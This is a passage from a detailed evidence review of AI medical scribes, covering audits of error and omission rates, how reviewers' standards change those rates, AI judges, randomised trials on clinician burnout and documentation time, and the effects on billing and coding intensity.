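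Based on these groups, Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to read some parts of a note most closely before signing: allergies and medicines, examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans written as though already carried out. A board could use this list in training. The list shows where errors occur, but the team did not measure which errors a signing clinician would catch.

### How much weight the 31% can bear

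The 31.3% is an average that depends on the mix of consultations the researchers chose. The rate was 43.4% for the British consultations, 28.3% for the American ones, 18.3% for the scripts with planted traps and 13.5% for the scripts without them. All the consultations were in English, none came from a hospital ward, and real visits are usually longer and messier.

Another limitation is that Claude Opus 5 proposed the candidate errors and was one of the two models that checked them, although it rejected more of them than GPT-5.5 did. It also discarded 7,780 candidates as unimportant before checking began, and nobody audited those. The results omit any error that no search proposed.

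Clinicians checked 33 of the 618 findings. A physician on the team judged 21 without knowing which candidates the models had accepted, and upheld 20. A clinician from outside the team upheld all 12 in her sample. But the team had also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the two clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors too. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when asked to check a flagged error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

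The team carried out the study at Composo, where the lead author works, and the authors disclose that they build evaluation tools commercially. Such a company benefits if hospitals believe that scribes need careful outside measurement. However, the team used none of its own products and released its prompts, model versions and all 618 findings, so others can rerun the method. They cannot recheck the figures for each scribe, because the notes remain private and the products unnamed.

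### The reviewer's instructions

The team's second result matters more for interpreting an error rate. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, which carried 1,295 of the candidates, using the same transcripts and settings but a different instruction.

Under the strict instruction, the reviewer had to reject a candidate error if it was a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention, a justified inference or clinically immaterial, or when in doubt. Under the lenient one, the reviewer had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. A hospital could plausibly write either instruction into its review form.

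| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted, out of 1,295 | Share of the 115 notes with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models plus a third to settle splits, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of accepted errors by eight and a half and raised the share of notes with an error from under a third to almost all. Changing the model under the strict instruction also doubled that share. The lenient reviewer accepted every error that the strict panel had accepted and added 889 more, so the two standards did not disagree about which errors were worst. Fox and colleagues do not claim that either figure is the true rate.

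The instruction also affected which kinds of error the panel accepted. The strict panel accepted 32.2% of the candidates from the search for wrong doses and measurements, but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings, compared with 54% to 86% in audits by human reviewers. If the panel had accepted omissions at the same rate as invented facts, omissions would have been the largest class.

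The panel also rejected some suspected omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The team found this in ten of the 40 rejected candidates it checked. Whether that counts as an error depends on which parts of the note the reader uses. For the man with the cough, the history could mention that his blood thinner was stopped while the medication list left this out, and a nurse who read only the list would not know.

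### Comparing two vendors' error rates

The measured error rate of AI-drafted notes depends on how reviewers look for errors and what they count as one, so a board can't reliably compare two vendors' rates unless both were measured the same way. Fox and colleagues report that Bergman and colleagues, who work for the vendor they evaluated, had the same notes checked in two ways. Clinicians reading unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer that the team had calibrated found them in 24.4%. In another vendor's study, the share of notes with a hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the reviewers treated reasonable clinical inference as supported.

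The ranking of scribes can also change with the standard. Under the strict instruction, the panel accepted candidates from the worst of the three scribes 4.5 times as often as candidates from the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped places. Scribe A had the lowest acceptance rate under both instructions.

A board should not use a vendor's error rate until the vendor explains what counted as an error, what the percentage was measured against, who reviewed the notes, and what instructions the reviewers had. Definitions can be hard to find. One vendor reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant items, but it counted a missing item as a defect only if the item was major or critical.

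In a fair comparison, both scribes draft notes from the same consultations, and the same reviewers check them without knowing which scribe wrote which. The comparison also needs more notes than a board might expect. With 115 notes, the confidence interval around Fox and colleagues' rate ran from 20.5% to 36.6%. By a standard calculation, a board would need about 330 notes from each vendor to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 25% from one of 35%. Reviewing all 660 would take almost 200 hours at 18 minutes a note, the median time per case for Canvas's evaluators.

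AI reviewers are cheaper than human ones. The model calls for the whole audit cost about $530, not counting the work of playing audio to the scribes in real time. A hospital that did the same with real visits would send complete transcripts to two model companies and would need privacy contracts with both.

NHS England's guidance, updated in July 2026, requires hospitals to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit their own documentation, but it sets no standard for producing that rate. The same month, the MHRA, Britain's device regulator, published guidance that an AI scribe which summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. NHS England had taken the opposite view in 2025. The MHRA's reasoning relies on the clinician's review, which leaves more of the checking to hospitals.

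### Other audits of scribes

For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A medical resident read the doctor's lines and a researcher read the patient's while one of two commercial scribes listened. The residents then found 127 errors in the drafts, spread over 31 of the 44 notes (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, a large difference given that the same team judged both in the same way. The residents had just read the script aloud, which probably made them better at noticing omissions than a doctor who signs her notes at the end of a clinic.

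Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes between December 2024 and February 2025. They marked each note against a list of key facts written in advance. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing or wrong, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions. The four commercial scribes missed or misstated between 16.7% and 23.3% of the facts, and a free one missed or misstated 46.1%. About three errors per case could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most serious error involved a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The clinician had ordered immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic, but the free scribe's note stated that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

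Anderson and colleagues also checked the transcripts of the four scribes that supplied one. These had about 14 significant errors each, but only a fifth reached the notes. The language model seems to have repaired or ignored many of the mishearings, so a poor transcript does not always mean a poor note. The scribes also got different facts wrong. Only 35.8% of the key facts were correct in all five scribes' notes, so testing one scribe reveals little about which facts another will miss.

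Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied notes from real patient visits. In a pilot at UC Davis Health in the summer of 2024, 31 physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and assessed 356 of the drafts from their own visits, using a short form the team had developed with the health system's AI oversight committee. The physicians found an omission in 18% of the drafts, a hallucination in 11.5%, and something misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. They thought 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

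About a third of those drafts had at least one error that the physician rated above negligible, close to Fox and colleagues' 31.3%. The match is probably a coincidence, since the methods have almost nothing in common. The UC Davis physicians knew their patients, but they typically reviewed a draft about four hours after the visit and checked it only against memory, so they could not report an omission if they had also forgotten the missing detail. They were also volunteers, and most did not complete the 20 assessments requested. The method's great advantage for a board is that it takes little time, with a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form.

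The lowest published error rates come from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Most of the team worked for Tortus AI, a London vendor. Fifty doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in notes that language models had written. The notes also omitted relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences.

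Those percentages look small beside the others because they are calculated per sentence. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 25-sentence note has a 31% chance of containing at least one. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share of notes would be lower, but the example shows how a vendor could accurately advertise either "1.5%" or "almost a third". Dividing omissions by the number of transcript sentences makes the tool look even better, because transcripts are full of greetings and small talk that no note should include.

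Changing the model won't fix some causes of omissions. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe's notes were longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer symptoms, partly because the doctors had not described the physical examination aloud in enough detail. The summaries were also worse for patients who switched languages during the visit. Video may help prevent some omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also received video while it recorded simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only ten of those were omissions.

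### Comparison with notes that people write

A 31% error rate may be a reason to reject or welcome an AI scribe, depending on how often doctors' own notes are wrong. Neither Fox and colleagues nor the audits by Biro, Anderson, Taylor and their colleagues had human-written notes for comparison.

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) compared notes drafted by Suki's AI scribe with notes written by specialist physicians for the same 97 recorded visits. Suki employed several of the researchers. Two reviewers scored each pair without knowing which note was which. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but wordier and slightly less accurate. Overall, the reviewers preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time.

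Reviewers found hallucinations in a fifth of the physicians' notes, which suggests that they were using the word broadly. The 11-point gap between the physicians' notes and the AI drafts is more informative than either rate, because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both. The physicians' notes were also unusual because specialists who had not been at the visits wrote them from recordings and transcripts, without the time pressure of a clinic. The team excluded visits with very poor audio and visits in other languages, and kept only recordings that contained nothing to identify the patient.

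Reddy and colleagues found less favourable results for AI in a 2026 study for the Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes from undisclosed vendors and 18 people wrote notes on five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored them, according to HealthDay (2026). The AI notes scored lower on every quality assessed. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, as Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), from the lead author's university, lists thoroughness and organisation, the two qualities on which Suki's notes had beaten the physicians', among the AI notes' particular weaknesses.

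The recordings may explain part of this. According to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, two of the five visits had speakers with accents, one had background noise, and both people wore masks in one. Palm and colleagues had removed the worst audio. They also tested one product, which its maker had chosen to study, while Reddy and colleagues tested eleven.

A smaller study, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared AI notes with the notes clinicians ordinarily write in an outpatient department. Across 18 pairs, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The sample is too small to prove much, but it is plausible that AI notes score higher than ordinary ones. Doctors probably write better notes for a study, with the recording at hand, than they do between patients, and hospitals are replacing the notes written between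 patients. A board can check this locally by including its clinicians' ordinary notes in the test.

The table shows what each percentage measures and where the researchers worked.

| Audit | Notes | Reviewers | Main result | Researchers' affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565, from mock or scripted consultations | AI models, with small clinician checks | 31.3% of notes had a verified error | Composo, which builds evaluation tools |
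| Biro and colleagues | 44, from scripts read aloud | Residents who had read the scripts | 70% of notes had an error | MedStar Health, Georgetown University |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70, from simulated visits | Graders with a list of key facts | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong | Oregon Health & Science University, MedStar Health |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | The physicians who held the visits | 18% of notes had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination | UC Davis |
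| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | 50 doctors | Hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences, omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences | Mostly Tortus AI, a vendor |
| Palm and colleagues | 194, from real recordings | Two blinded clinicians per note | Hallucinations in 31% of AI notes, 20% of physicians' | Includes Suki, the vendor |
| Reddy and colleagues, as reported by HealthDay | AI and human notes on five simulated visits | 30 raters | AI notes scored lower than human notes | University of Washington, Veterans Health Administration |

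Most of these tests also covered older tools. The audits by Palm, Anderson and Taylor and their colleagues tested tools from 2024 and early 2025. Canvas's scores jumped when it moved to newer models, which suggests that today's scribes may do better. But newer models still make errors, which Fox and colleagues found in notes from June and August 2026.

### Scoring a note's overall quality

Several of these studies used the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which predates generative AI. A reader scores the note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, for a total of 9 to 45: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites scores of about 36.6 for a "good" note and 26.2 for a "bad" one.

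A note can score well overall despite serious errors, because accuracy is only one of the nine items scored and a tidy, readable draft gains points on most of the others. The scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested averaged 36, about the score of a good note, while getting a quarter of the key facts wrong. Scribe A had the lowest error rate in that study but scored below Scribe C, whose notes read better. Six primary care scribes in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* all omitted information, yet the evaluators rated the notes from all six "good" or "excellent".

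Raters may also disagree. In 2017, Walker and colleagues had two raters score each of 220 emergency department notes, some of them written by human scribes. The scores depended more on the rater than on the note. Fox and colleagues report a correlation of 0.07 between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the raters rank the notes identically and 0 means one rater's scores don't help predict the other's.

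Palm and colleagues report high agreement on a modified PDQI-9, but they used a different statistic, rWG, which compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread that random scoring would produce. If one rater gives a note 4 and the other gives it 5, rWG is 0.75, which counts as high agreement. If they give the next note 5 and 4, rWG is again 0.75, although they disagree about which note is better. When nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5, raters can have a high rWG and still be unable to tell two scribes apart. One of the cardiology raters also gave consistently lower scores, so a scribe whose notes happened to go to that rater would have looked worse.

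Researchers also alter the scale. Palm and colleagues dropped the "up to date" item and added items on fairness and suitability for the specialty, and other studies report totals out of 40 or 50. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable, and a board that uses the scale should have the same people rate every note.

In 2025, Croxford and colleagues published a newer scale for summaries of existing records, the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9). It adapts the older PDQI-9 to summaries that a language model writes from a chart, and includes an item on whether the summary cites its sources. The two names are easy to confuse, and the outpatient study with 18 pairs of notes used the PDQI-9 but labelled its table of results "PDSQI".

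### Drafts from the chart

There are fewer audits of chart-based drafts, and many tested models that hospitals no longer use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency department encounters. The summaries were generally accurate but prone to hallucinations and omissions, though individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Different kinds of error tended to appear in different parts of the summary. If a hospital's own tool shows the same pattern, the hospital could use it to tell reviewers where to look.

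A small study of intensive care records, *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, shows why a hallucination rate alone can mislead. Of the three systems compared, only the GPT-4 one hallucinated, four times in all. In one case, it wrote that the plan was not to place a central line in a patient who already had one. ChatGPT and Llama 2 left out crucial events and treatments, and a summary that says less has fewer chances to state something false. A board that limited hallucinations but not omissions would have picked the less useful tools.

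Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies. It cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested their summariser on data from another institution or population and only one analysed the risk to patients. It also describes a more favourable comparison by Van Veen and colleagues, in which language models' summaries were as good as those of medical experts in 45% of cases and better in 36%.

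Hospital-course summaries are harder to audit than visit notes. A reviewer can read the transcript of a 15-minute visit in a few minutes, but a two-week stay may fill hundreds of entries, many of them copied from one another. Fox and colleagues cite an older study in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated. The chart may also be wrong. If a doctor copied forward an outdated medication list and the draft repeats it, an auditor who treats the chart as the truth will mark the draft correct. An audit against the chart therefore cannot show whether the next doctor gets accurate information.

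### AI judges

Reading drafts takes so much clinician time that hospitals and vendors would like to hand some of the reading to an AI checker. This works fairly well for checking the statements that a draft contains. Chung and colleagues (2026) gave an AI checker the patient's record and asked whether the record supported each statement in generated hospital-course summaries. Fox and colleagues report that the best version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements. At that rate, the checker and the clinicians would differ on about two statements in a summary of 30.

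AI judges are much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), tested whether judges could tell intact notes from notes with a known fact removed. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 when a fact had been added or altered. Rewording the instructions did not help when judges had the limited computing time they usually get.

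Breaking the search for omissions into steps helped somewhat. The judge first lists the facts established in the transcript, then checks the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A version that did everything in a single prompt caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed facts that were missing from their proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note.

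At those rates, if a hospital ran the single-prompt version on 1,000 drafts, 150 of which had an omission, it would flag about 55 of the 150 and miss the other 95. It would also flag about 53 drafts that were fine. The rates come from the test set and did not hold for notes from the three commercial scribes, so a hospital would first have to set the judge's threshold on a sample of its own notes that clinicians had found to be clean.

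That step assumes that clinicians agree on which notes are clean. When Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A board that wants to use an AI judge therefore first has to write its own definition of an error, with examples, and have two clinicians apply it to the same drafts. It could then reasonably leave most of the search for unsupported statements to the judge and have its reviewers read the transcript or chart to find what the draft leaves out.

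## Effects on clinicians, billing and patients, from trials and before-and-after studies

An audit checks only the draft, so it cannot show whether the doctor went home earlier, what the hospital charged for the visit, or whether the patient came to harm. To measure these effects, researchers compare clinicians who have an AI scribe with clinicians who don't, or the same clinicians before and after they get one. Most of these studies measure how clinicians feel and how long they spend on notes. There is less evidence on billing, and even less on patients' health.

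### Randomised trials

Doctors who volunteer to use a new AI scribe probably differ from those who don't. A randomised trial addresses this by randomly choosing which participants get the tool.

In a two-month trial that began in November 2024, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*) divided 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA, from 14 specialties, into three groups. One group got DAX Copilot, another got a competing scribe called Nabla, and the third wrote notes as usual. The main measure was the time physicians spent writing notes. Compared with the control group, physicians with Nabla cut that time by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), and those with DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance.

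Physicians in the two scribe groups used a scribe in roughly 15,000 of their 48,349 visits, fewer than a third. The averages therefore probably understate a scribe's effect in visits where doctors use one. They better reflect what a hospital can expect if it buys licences and lets doctors decide when to use a scribe.

Both scribe groups also reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload than the control group. The differences were modest, such as 0.32 points on an exhaustion scale from 0 to 4 for DAX Copilot, and Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm them. The DAX Copilot group felt less exhausted even though they saved no measurable time. The scribe may have reduced their mental effort. But they also knew they had the new tool, and if they were pleased to get it, they may have rated their work more favorably for a while.

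The physicians rated the frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies at 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, or about "occasionally". The investigators recorded one mild adverse event. The ratings cover only the errors that physicians noticed.

The trial at UW Health, the source of *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, was smaller but ran longer. All 66 practitioners, 48 of them physicians, eventually got Abridge's scribe (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The trial randomly assigned each of them to start in week 1, 7 or 13 of its 24 weeks, and those still waiting served as the comparison group (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*, 2026). This stepped-wedge design suits a hospital that intends to give everyone the tool but cannot train them all at once.

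The trial's two main outcomes, burnout and professional fulfilment, were measured by survey. On a burnout scale from 1 to 5, scores fell by 0.44 points with the scribe (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62; Xi, 2026, *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers*). The share of practitioners with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), but the investigators count this gain as unproven because they had split the usual 0.05 threshold between the two outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025. Time spent in notes fell by about 21 minutes a day.

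These practitioners used the scribe for a median of 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA, which may partly explain the stronger result. They had agreed in advance to use it and had to own an Apple device, and nearly all their patients preferred to speak English. The benefits lasted for the whole trial, so they were not just early excitement. But everyone knew who had the scribe, and practitioners who volunteered and then had to wait 12 weeks for it may have felt worse than if there had been no trial.

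Afshar and Baumann also report average quality scores for 7,966 of the scribe's notes, including 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Under the playbook, an AI judge does this scoring. AI judges are poor at noticing missing facts, so the thoroughness score deserves less weight than the accuracy score. Averages also hide rare dangerous notes, and the investigators don't report how many serious errors or safety reports there were.

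*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, May 2026) reports Duke's trial, which gave 160 outpatient clinicians two scribes, one after the other, in random order. It had no usual-care group. Product B raised clinicians' satisfaction with their workflow more than product A did (by 2.51 against 1.91 points on a seven-point scale) and saved them about three more minutes a day in notes. Burnout scores fell with both products, and the difference between the two was too small to matter.

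*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) lists the Duke trial among the randomised evidence that scribes reduce burnout. That label is misleading for burnout, because the trial randomised only the order in which clinicians used the two scribes. It can show that scribe B beat scribe A, but the fall in burnout was measured against the clinicians' own earlier answers, with no control group that went without a scribe.

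*Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26*, a physician's column (Dr. Jayne, 2026), adds details about the trial. The participants were the first 160 to return the opening survey, they had no scribe-free break between the two products, and the trial ran over the holidays. Five reported moderate safety concerns, including the scribe confusing speakers, cutting too much from summaries, and omitting parts of the assessment and plan. Such concerns were more common in subspecialty notes, possibly because specialists get worse drafts or have more exact ideas of what a note should contain.

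All three trials took place in outpatient clinics with ambient scribes, so a board that is considering hospital-course summaries can't borrow their results.

### Minutes saved, and when

AI scribes saved between 7 and 22 minutes a day in the first two trials, according to Karandeep Singh, the chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, in a post about a paper he co-wrote, which OncoDaily republished. He said some of these savings may be overestimates because the figures rely on Epic's own usage data, and he cautioned hospitals against expecting scribes to pay for themselves through extra visits.

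Larger non-randomised studies point to savings of similar size. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, weighted a control group to resemble the clinicians in a scribe pilot. Scribe users spent 1.8 fewer minutes on notes per appointment, a 15.9% reduction, but saw no more patients each month. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study comparing more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. Lisa Rotenstein of the University of California, San Francisco, led that study, according to RheumNow.

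The picture is weaker for work after hours, which is what many doctors most want to escape.

| Source | Comparison | Work in the record after hours |
|---|---|---|
| Afshar and Baumann | Practitioners with a scribe against those still waiting | About 30 minutes less, but only about 11 minutes less, and no longer significant, without the highest 3% of observations |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Two scribes against each other | No meaningful difference |
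| Pearlman and colleagues | Scribe users against weighted controls | No difference per appointment |
| RheumNow, on Rotenstein's study | Scribe users against other clinicians | No significant difference |
| Epic | The vendor's own figure | About 26% less |

Controlled studies give the least encouraging results on the outcome that Epic's figure measures. The figure may still be right for Epic's tool, which is newer than the ones in these studies. A board that hears it should ask how this outcome changed over the same months for clinicians at the same hospitals who did not use the tool.

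The time saved also depends on how the doctor wrote notes before. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, includes a pilot by Morey and colleagues in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for each adult patient with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. UW Health has since cut the number of clinicians who use remote human scribes from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million, but some of the other 215 may now spend more time on their notes.

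### Studies with no comparison group

The most striking results come from hospitals that surveyed their own staff before and after introducing AI scribes. MultiCare Health System in Tacoma, Washington, enrolled about 550 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a comparison of three vendors' scribes. Its chief medical information officer, Michael Han, said in *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy* (Becker's Hospital Review) that 60% had at least one symptom of burnout before the comparison, and 16% of those using a scribe did afterwards. The share who said they enjoyed their work rose from 11% to 37%, whichever vendor's scribe they used.

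The fall at MultiCare was 44 percentage points, compared with 21 points in high exhaustion at UW Health, whose study had a comparison group. The two surveys measured different things, so the difference between these figures proves little, but MultiCare's study design does not rule out several other explanations for its result.

Burnout changes over time for reasons unrelated to software. Sucharitrak cites national surveys in which the share of US physicians with at least one burnout symptom fell from 62.8% in 2021 to 45.2% in 2023, and generative AI reached health care only around the end of that period. A before-and-after study of an unrelated change made in 2021 could therefore have shown a large drop in burnout.

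Note-writing time can also change without a scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a rapid review, describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time in notes per encounter fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users over the same period. In a before-and-after study, the scribe would have appeared to save half a minute per encounter, but users' time fell only about 12 seconds more than non-users'.

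Dropouts may also have lowered the rate, because Han's second figure covers clinicians "using the tool", and those who disliked it may have stopped using it. But dropouts alone can hardly explain a fall as large as MultiCare's. If a scribe had no effect on 100 clinicians, 60 of whom had symptoms, the rate would fall to about 17% only if 52 of those 60 were missing from the second survey and none of the other 40 were. Some of the improvement at MultiCare is therefore probably real, at least in how the clinicians felt. The survey cannot show how much of it came from the scribe.

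Other pilots chose their participants in ways that favour the tool. Sutter Health in California picked 100 clinicians for its evaluation, including clinical leaders and "informatics champions" (Stults, Deng and colleagues, *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, 2025). A survey at Mass General Brigham and Emory covered only clinicians who had used a scribe for at least 42 days (HealthDay, *Ambient documentation technology helps to reduce clinician burnout*, 2025), so it excluded anyone who gave up in the first month.

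*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) covers several health systems. Burnout in the sample fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, according to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group, that they analysed only people who completed both surveys, and that the surveys weren't anonymous. They suggest that early adopters may have answered favourably to please the leaders who had brought in the tool.

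Thirty days is also short enough to mislead in either direction. Novelty may make the AI scribe look better in the first weeks, or learning to use it may slow people down. The narrative review *For the record* cites a study in which after-hours documentation first rose with an AI scribe and later fell, though human scribes were also reviewing the notes.

In some studies, doctors decide at each visit whether to use the tool, as attending physicians did in a Stanford study described in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that in an academic emergency department studied by Preiksaitis and colleagues, a tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of the encounters with a scribe. They used it mostly for less urgent patients and for visits without an interpreter. On-shift documentation took 28% less time in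 encounters with a scribe, but some of those encounters would have been quicker to write up anyway.

The weakness of these studies matters most when a board decides what to promise. The board can tell clinicians that an AI scribe will probably make their working days feel lighter, but the evidence does not justify telling the finance department that burnout will fall by three-quarters or that each doctor will be able to see several more patients.

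The relief may also have a downside that few of these studies measure. Sucharitrak argues that AI often replaces writing with checking, and may move some of the work from doctors to nurses and assistants, whose burnout researchers rarely study. Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at Mass General Brigham, doubts that the modest time savings in Rotenstein's study fully explain the change in burnout. If she is right, doctors may feel better partly because reading a note is less tiring than remembering a visit and composing the note themselves. That would be a benefit, but a smaller one if reading were easier because doctors did it less carefully.

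### Do drafted notes raise bills?

Coders bill from the note, so a fuller note can support more diagnoses and a higher level of visit, which researchers call greater "coding intensity". If a man with a cough mentions his nosebleeds and the scribe records them, the coder has one more thing to code. The higher bill would be accurate, and a bill based on a hurried doctor's shorter note would have been too low. If the scribe invents an examination, the higher bill is wrong. Insurers would pay more in both cases, so a rise in codes alone doesn't show whether anyone has done something wrong.

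The UW Health team scored how well the diagnosis codes on the final bill matched each note in a sample of 6,110, half of them written with the scribe. Professional coders set the standard. Scribe notes averaged 6.87 out of 10 and other notes 5.94. The higher score is good for compliance, since bills are supposed to match the record. But the score only measures agreement with the note, so if a scribe invents a diagnosis and the doctor signs it, the bill can match the note perfectly and still be wrong. The score also doesn't show whether the scribe notes led to larger bills.

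Evidence on revenue is scarce and hard to interpret. In Rotenstein's study, scribe users each brought in an average of $167 more a month because they saw slightly more patients, according to TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time*. The researchers called the sum nominal. *For the record* cites a much larger effect, a 12.1% rise in work relative value units, which measure the amount and difficulty of the services a clinician bills for. But people also reviewed the AI's notes in that case, and the units rise with more visits as well as higher-level ones, so the figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from the software's coding. MultiCare tracked coding outcomes in its three-vendor comparison, but Han's published remarks concern burnout and enjoyment of work.

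The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) rejects as unsubstantiated the claim by some commercial insurers that hospitals' AI tools are inflating coding intensity. The association argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient settings. Its own analysis with the company Vizient found that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. The association also points to changes in coding guidelines, and says that hospitals audit their coding and that people still validate the codes.

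The association also accuses insurers of using automated edits to cut payments for higher-level visits without reading the records, and of coding aggressively when that raises their own income. It cites an estimate from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. The complaint may well be fair, but it is irrelevant to whether a scribe raises a doctor's codes.

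The argument about sicker patients is more relevant, but its evidence comes from the wrong period and setting. Most of the increase from 2019 to 2024 came before scribes were common, which shows that coding intensity can rise without them but not that they add nothing to it. The case-mix figures also describe hospital care, while the trials of scribes took place in outpatient clinics. The assurance that people validate the codes depends on the same review that boards worry about, since a coder who never met the patient can only check the code against the note.

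A University of Minnesota team is using Medicare claims from across the country to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted AI scribes (McDill, 2026). The team will measure the number of visits, the number of diagnoses, the share of higher-level visits (which also have higher copays for patients) and total spending, and will try to separate extra visits from more intensive coding. Hannah Neprash, who co-leads the study, said health systems are adopting the scribes "willy-nilly." The study is due to finish in December 2026.

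Claims data show whether codes rose, but not whether patients had the coded conditions. To check this in its own bills, a hospital has to compare a sample of the notes behind its higher codes with the recordings, if it still has them.

### Patients' health

None of the three trials made patients' health its main outcome. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the researchers want studies of the effects on the quality, cost and experience of care. UW Health came closer by listing patient follow-up within two weeks as a secondary outcome, but neither Xi nor Rethinking Clinical Trials gives a result for it. Even a reported result would be hard to interpret, since a patient may come back quickly because the first visit missed something or because a careful doctor asked him to.

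UW Health also invited 856 patients for interviews. The 20 who took part said that their clinicians seemed more attentive and explained things more clearly, and that the notes were easier to read. Their comments are believable, since a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient, but patients may not know when a readable note is missing a drug.

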